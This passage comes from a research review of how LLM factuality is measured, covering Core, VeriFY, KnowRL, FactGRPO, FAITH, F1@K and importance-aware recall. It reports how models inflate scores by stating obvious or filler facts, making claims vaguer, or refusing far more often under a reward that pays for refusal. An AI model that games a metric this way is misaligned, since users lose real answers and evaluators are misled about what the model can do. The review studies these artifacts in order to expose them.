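As the claims covered more samples, accuracy rose on both question sets in the study and stayed within the guaranteed range. The method can therefore control how often its claims are true, but a more accurate claim may give the reader very little information. For example, when asked where Pepi Litman was born, the model usually answered Kyiv, which is wrong. The rewrites widened this to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a centre anywhere in Ukraine.

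Jiang and colleagues also report that their small model is more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. But they changed the grading prompt so that it would not penalize answers for being less specific than the reference. The small model may therefore have scored higher by giving vaguer answers, without containing more factual knowledge.

The team used the rewritten claims to train a model that can adjust claims from other texts. When they applied it to biographies, FActScore rose. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level they show. Given a claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it kept the full date at the lowest level and gave only the year at the next. At a higher level it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

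The paper says this approach has an advantage over deletion because it preserves information from all the claims. That is true of the year, but the last version keeps almost nothing a reader could use.

### Core: giving less credit to obvious claims

The same three researchers had worked on Core, the metric that guards against obvious and repeated claims. In the Core paper, Jiang and colleagues give a claim c the following weight, based on background statements such as "this person breathes":

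w(c) = −log P(c | background)

where a language-inference model estimates how likely the claim is, given the background. A claim with a probability of 90% has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of about 4.6.

Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another and a minimum share follow from the sentences they came from. If an answer includes the claims that Ma was born in 1955 and that he was born in the 1950s, Core keeps only the first. It also drops claims that the background already implies. The checker then verifies only the selected claims, and the score is the share that the source supports.

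To test the metric, the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious facts or repeated easy ones.

| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

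By FActScore alone, GPT-2 stating the obvious looks far more factual than Mistral writing normally. Adding Core reverses this ranking and lowers the score of the ordinary biographies by only about four points. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers more than it did for the biographies, from 83.4 to 71.3, but it cut the score of answers that stated the obvious from 83.6 to 4.2.

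In another test, the team made about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies false, then added sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did when Core was used.

Core offers less protection against a single vague claim. The weights affect which claims it selects, but every selected claim then counts equally. If "born in the 1950s" is the only claim about Ma's birth, neither the rest of the answer nor the background implies it, so it counts as much as the exact year would. Comparing the total weight of the supported claims before and after a correction would show the loss. If the background makes the year 1% likely and the decade 10% likely, replacing the year with the decade lowers the weight from 4.6 to 2.3.

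Core is also still a measure of precision, so it needs the number of supported claims next to it.

### Fewer errors through more refusals

*KGHaluBench* (2026) tested how well models could describe particular entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Abstentions account for the whole difference in hallucination rates, since Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on under 3%.

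A model that spends longer on a question can also hallucinate less mainly because it declines to answer more often. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without web access and told most of them to answer only when sure. With more reasoning effort, Grok-3 mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points. Of the questions it answered wrongly at the lower effort but not at the higher one, it declined to answer 93.1% and answered only 6.9% correctly. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters declined to answer 88.8% of such questions.

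More effort can also have the opposite effect, leading a model to guess at questions it would otherwise decline. The hallucination rate of gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. In one example, the model's reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues argue that more computation can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never learned, such as an obscure person's birthday.

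Some methods are better than others at choosing which answers to withhold. *Do I Really Know?*, the paper that describes the self-consistency filter, also presents VeriFY, which trains a model to answer a question, ask itself a related one, answer the original again and decline if its two answers conflict. False answers in the training examples don't count towards the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to repeat them. The paper compares VeriFY with the filter and with ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. Each cell in the last three columns shows wrong answers avoided and correct answers lost per 100 TriviaQA questions.

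| Model | Originally correct, wrong | Refusal training | Self-consistency filter | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0, 22.0 | 15.1, 12.7 | 10.7, 3.0 | 12.3, 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5, 40.5 | 34.8, 22.0 | 38.8, 40.7 | 26.8, 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1, 32.2 | 24.3, 14.2 | 25.3, 12.2 | 22.4, 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5, 21.4 | 10.0, 9.2 | 19.7, 31.4 | 9.0, 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9, 14.8 | 5.3, 9.7 | 12.7, 21.5 | 4.7, 4.9 |

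(These figures are for the version of VeriFY that leaves only the false answers out of the objective.)

VeriFY loses the fewest correct answers on all five models, but it usually avoids fewer wrong ones too. On Gemma, it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. On Llama 3.1 8B, the harm would have to be about equal to the good. The self-consistency filter removes more correct answers than wrong ones on three of the models, which its error rate alone would not show.

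Llama 3.2 3B also gave some new correct answers with VeriFY. For every 100 questions, VeriFY made the model decline 6.3 that it had answered correctly before, but its number of correct answers fell by only 1.2, so at least 5 must have been newly correct.

Counting lost correct answers still doesn't show whether a model declines at the right times, because the model may have guessed some of those answers. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a cleaner test with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appears once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. The model can abstain in both versions but should do so only when the correct answer is missing, so declining every question gives it no advantage.

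### What a hedge can tell the reader

Hedging can show the reader which claims to check, though it doesn't correct them. Suppose a model hedges ten of the 20 claims in the earlier answer, four of them true and six false. The other ten are then eight true and two false, the same as in the heavy cut. A reader can ignore the hedged claims and get the same information as from the cut version, or check them and recover up to four true claims that deletion would have removed. But a scorer that ignores the hedging words and counts every claim gives this answer 0.60, the same as the original, and gives the cut version 0.80.

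Declining to answer can also be informative. *KGHaluBench* recommends what it calls constructive abstention, in which the model tells users how to find reliable information themselves.

The benefit of hedging depends on whether the hedges are in the right places and whether readers understand them. Jiang and colleagues point out that words like "likely" have no exact meaning, and that a stated 80% may reflect how sure the model is rather than how often it is right. They prefer vaguer claims partly for this reason, since "born in the 1950s" makes a definite claim. But unlike "the 1950s", a hedged "1951" gives the reader a specific date to check.

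Researchers could measure how useful hedges are by scoring plain and hedged claims separately. In the example, precision is 0.80 for the plain claims and 0.40 for the hedged ones. If the model had placed its hedges at random, both would be about 0.60, and readers couldn't use the hedges to decide which claims to doubt.

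## An independent re-test and the limits of completeness scores

Most of the results so far come from the teams that developed the methods, and each team chose its own model, prompts and metric. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one model with five published methods and scored all the results the same way. These methods retrain the model instead of correcting it during decoding, but the study still tests the scores used to evaluate both kinds of method.

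### Five methods on one model

FLAME and FactAlign train a model on answers ranked or labelled by factuality. The other three methods, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, use reinforcement learning. FactGRPO is the study's name for the method of Chen and colleagues, whose model answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law.

Amatya and colleagues applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trained models then wrote biographies and answered general factual prompts from Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore extracted the claims and checked each against ten web search results. The table shows averages for 490 biographies. Its last two columns give no credit for claims that don't address the prompt.

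| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.472 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.468 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.440 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.466 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
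| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.019 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method significantly raised ordinary precision, and all five reduced the number of supported claims. On 248 general prompts, the differences in precision were also small, except for FAITH, whose precision fell from 0.618 to 0.101.

### The three-word biography

FAITH has the highest biography precision, 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the untrained model. But its biographies average three words and 0.4 supported claims, while the untrained model's average 274 words and 12.0 supported claims. The loss of content is obvious from these counts and from F1@20, which falls from 0.370 to 0.037.

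This is more informative about precision than about FAITH. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the task as giving short answers to factual questions, and they trained their models on trivia and science questions with answers of a few words. A model trained that way will naturally give a few words when asked for a biography. Amatya and colleagues count long answers as a fair test because *FAITH* presents its method as a general way to make models more factual.

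FAITH's low precision on the general prompts also depends on a scoring convention. Most of its answers there contained no claim VeriScore could check, and the study gave those answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out raises FAITH's precision from 0.101 to 0.781, above the untrained model's 0.618. The released FActScore code also skips answers without claims, so only its length penalty would keep FAITH from scoring highest.

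FAITH's near-empty biographies may be better for some readers. The untrained model's biographies average 15.6 unsupported claims and fewer supported ones. By the earlier measure of reader value, FAITH's biographies are better if an unsupported claim does more than about three quarters as much harm as a supported one does good.

KnowRL's published gain has a similar explanation. Its developers reported that accuracy on SimpleQA's short questions rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of these questions, the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy still rose, from 2.00% to 5.71%, because it excludes refusals, which increased from 10.2% to 93.0% of the questions.

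KnowRL's reward encourages refusal. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds.

### The gain that survived

Apart from FAITH's artefact, one gain on the common benchmark was statistically significant. FactGRPO raised F1@20 on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 when only relevant claims were counted. The gain was no longer significant with K set at 23 instead of 20.

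The claim counts are less favourable to FactGRPO. Its biographies had 1.9 fewer supported claims than the untrained model's and only 0.3 fewer unsupported ones. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have removed fewer supported ones.

F1@20 can rise despite this loss because recall is capped at 20 supported claims per biography. The untrained model wrote 12.0 supported claims per biography on average, but its recall of 0.472 means that only 9.4 of them counted. The other 2.6 were above the cap, compared with 0.8 for FactGRPO. Nearly all the supported claims that FactGRPO lost were therefore above the cap and had not counted towards recall.

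The study doesn't show that FactGRPO's much larger published gains were wrong. Chen and colleagues reported that biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, but they retrained the whole model for roughly 3,700 steps. Amatya and colleagues trained a small adapter for 400 steps and predicted that the gain would be far smaller. They also left out FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved text, and trained each method only once.

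The study's best result came from a model that FactAlign's developers had released. On 190 LongFact prompts, it made about as many claims as the model it started from (45.2 compared with 46.0), but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The gain didn't carry over when Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without part of the original training data, and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401.

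### Filler claims

A strict improvement can still consist of filler, meaning supported claims that don't address the prompt. Chen and colleagues saw this when they added a small bonus for supported claims to a reward based on precision. Precision rose from the original model's 45.0% to 74.5%, supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 38.3, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.5. But an automatic judge preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time, and the team found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant.

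Replacing the bonus with a reward for relevance raised the judge's preference to 54.4%. Supported claims still increased, but only to 29.0.

Amatya and colleagues found more extreme cases in a FactGRPO run without the relevance reward. The model's response to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez consisted of a disclaimer that it might not have any information and an explanation of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. The model's answer about Rangi Te Kanawa was mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

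To measure how common filler was, the team had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant. The published figures are consistent with keeping irrelevant claims in the total but not counting them as supported, which can only lower precision. For the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the general prompts.

The filter also changed some comparisons. On the general prompts, FactGRPO's precision was slightly above the untrained model's before filtering (0.624 versus 0.618) and below it afterwards (0.471 versus 0.491). On biographies, the filter widened FAITH's lead over the untrained model from 2.3 to 8.9 points, making the lead statistically significant. A three-word answer can contain almost no filler, so a relevance filter makes this artefact worse unless readers also look at the counts.

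Training probably wasn't the main source of the filler. The filter removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. On the general prompts, it removed 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. Although FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, 400 training steps barely changed how much filler the model wrote.

These figures probably overstate the amount of filler. Two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it rejected were irrelevant. They had been told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so the true share of rejected claims that were irrelevant may be below 55%. If 55% also holds for the supported claims the filter rejected, real filler accounts for about 4 of the 7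 points the untrained model lost on biographies and 7 of the 13 it lost on the general prompts.

### The effect of K

When K is the median number of claims across the tested models, adding or removing a model can change everyone's score. Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for the same biographies using the medians from five groups of models. (The FactGRPO row is for the run without the relevance reward.)

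| Version | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 23 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.382 | 0.347 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score changes by 0.11 although its text stays the same. K was 5 when the group included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median. Including models that write very little therefore makes every short answer look more complete.

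The six models in the study rank in the same order at all five values of K, so K matters less for comparisons within one study than for comparisons between studies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also defines K differently, as the median number of supported claims instead of all claims. The untrained model's biographies average 12.0 supported claims and 27.6 claims in total, so the two definitions could give very different values.

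A single K also sets the same standard for every prompt, even though a question about the number of planets needs far fewer facts than one about the causes of a war. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERIFACT* that this can overestimate the completeness of answers to simple questions and underestimate it for complex ones.

### Which claims count as supported

The choice of evidence affected the scores more than any of the training methods that produced long answers. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and its supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims the web results had supported.

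Changing the source also changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when the source was web search and above it when the source was Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. A method can therefore look better or worse depending on whether the claims it removes appear in the chosen source.

Claim extraction adds more noise. When the team ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. It also counted some near-identical repeats and some items that were not claims, such as song titles from a list of Mindy Smith's releases.

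The audit of 300 claims also checked VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. They judged the other 35% of rejected claims to be supported by the evidence, so VeriScore probably underestimates precision.

It can also miss content loss. Suppose a correction deletes ten claims that VeriScore marks as unsupported. S stays the same and precision rises, so the edit appears to remove no supported content. But at the audit's error rate, three or four of those claims would actually be supported.

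Applying the audit's rates to the untrained model's biographies gives about 17 supported and 10.5 unsupported claims, instead of 12.0 and 15.6. FAITH's near-empty answers would then be better only if an unsupported claim did about 1.6 times as much harm as a supported one did good. The correction is rough because the audit sampled each label in equal numbers, not in proportion to its actual frequency.

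### Comparing answers with a list of facts

Counting supported claims doesn't show which facts an answer leaves out. The alternative is to collect facts that a good answer should contain and check how many of them appear. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari and colleagues do this with a measure called importance-aware recall:

1. They retrieve documents about the prompt, using Wikipedia for biographies and Google for LongFact prompts.
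2. A language model extracts short facts from these documents, and the method merges duplicates.
3. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it answers the prompt, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
4. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, adds them to get the fact's importance, and ranks the facts. It can keep them all or only the most important.
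5. Another check decides whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact.

The score is then

importance-aware recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts in the set

For example, suppose the set for Yo-Yo Ma has three facts: he is a cellist (importance 2.0), he was born in 1955 (1.5), and he appeared on a children's television programme (0.5). An answer that gives his profession and exact birth year scores 3.5 / 4.0, or 0.88. If a correction changes "1955" to "the 1950s", the answer no longer implies the year, and the score falls to 0.50.

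Recall at K would stay the same, and it would give full credit even if all K supported claims were about the history of the cello. Importance-aware recall gives no credit for those claims unless they are in the set, so filler and vaguer wording are not easy ways to raise it.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 583 prompts from three sources. The results below count all facts equally.

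| Prompts | Facts in the set (average) | Precision across models | Recall across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact | 7.4 | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm (varied writing tasks) | 10.2 | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

They conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. The gap is clear on the LongForm prompts and smaller on biographies, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

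Models did better on the most important facts than on the full set. Writing more improved recall only up to a point. On LongFact, Gemini wrote about eight claims for every fact in the set and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but also the lowest precision. GPT-4o mini wrote about five claims per fact and had 42.6% recall and the highest precision.

The fact sets are probably part of the reason the biography scores are so low. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 36 claims per biography but covered only 5% of the facts, or roughly one fact in every two biographies. The prompt for extracting facts calls for "new insights or something unusual" and discourages general statements, so the sets may leave out some of the basic facts that most biographies contain. The model's precision was also low, at 8.0%, compared with 35.1% when Amatya and colleagues checked its biographies of a larger set of people against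 web search. The retrieved documents probably contained too little evidence to support many true claims.

### What a list of facts can miss

A fact missing from the retrieved documents can't count towards recall, however important it is. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this and add that mistakes in retrieval, extraction and checking can affect the final score. They report no human check of the importance ratings.

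Other ways of building the list also leave facts out. Liu and colleagues combined verified facts from the answers of four leading models, and used popular human answers for questions from Reddit. The combined list omits any fact that was missing from all four models' answers, so a method that produces rarer facts would get no credit for them.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that recall can penalize an answer for leaving out false information that appears in the source documents. They also measured how reliably three methods identify missing facts, with people reviewing each method's output for 50 answers. Splitting all the texts into short statements and comparing them in pairs gave a fully correct result for 48% of the answers. Comparing the texts through questions and answers did so for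 66%. Giving a language model the question, the documents and the answer, and asking it what was missing, did so for 88%.

The simple method's accuracy depended more on which language model did the checking. Pairwise comparison probably did worst because it judges each statement without its context, a risk for any measure that works with isolated claims.

The importance ratings help more for some questions than for others. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove the most important information from answers to 6,733 questions. When the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, it deleted the sentence saying he was Apache. FActScore hardly changed. On open-ended prompts such as biographies, it went from 83.62% to 83.58%, although the average number of claims fell from 29.0 to 20.0 and answers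 lost roughly eight supported claims each.

Recall measured against a list of facts did fall. The table compares recall of all the facts with recall of only those a language model labelled vital.

| Questions | Recall of all facts | Recall of vital facts |
|---|---|---|
| One specific answer | 27.7% → 19.1% | 52.4% → 27.5% |
| Open-ended | 24.4% → 18.6% | 40.9% → 29.9% |

For questions with one specific answer, recall of vital facts fell by almost half, while recall of all facts fell by about a third. For open-ended prompts, the two measures fell by similar proportions, 27% and 24%, so the importance labels added little. Wanner and colleagues explain that there is no agreed order of importance for the facts in a biography. One reader may care more about a person's birthplace, and another about their achievements. Much of the evidence on decoding-time correction comes from biographies, where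 importance ratings seem to help least.

Checking for one particular fact can also be difficult. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in one specified fact, which one summary left out. It tested a simplified version of importance-aware recall, without retrieval or weighting, in which two language models judged whether the fact was present. This method often failed to tell the complete summary from the incomplete one, with an AUROC of 0.622 (0.5 is chance).

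Their own method changes the fact in the source document and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the original fact. The method reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 across four models, but only 0.59 to 0.62 after the team subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning. Much of the signal therefore came from matching words, which is a problem for judging corrections because a rewrite may keep a fact but word it differently.
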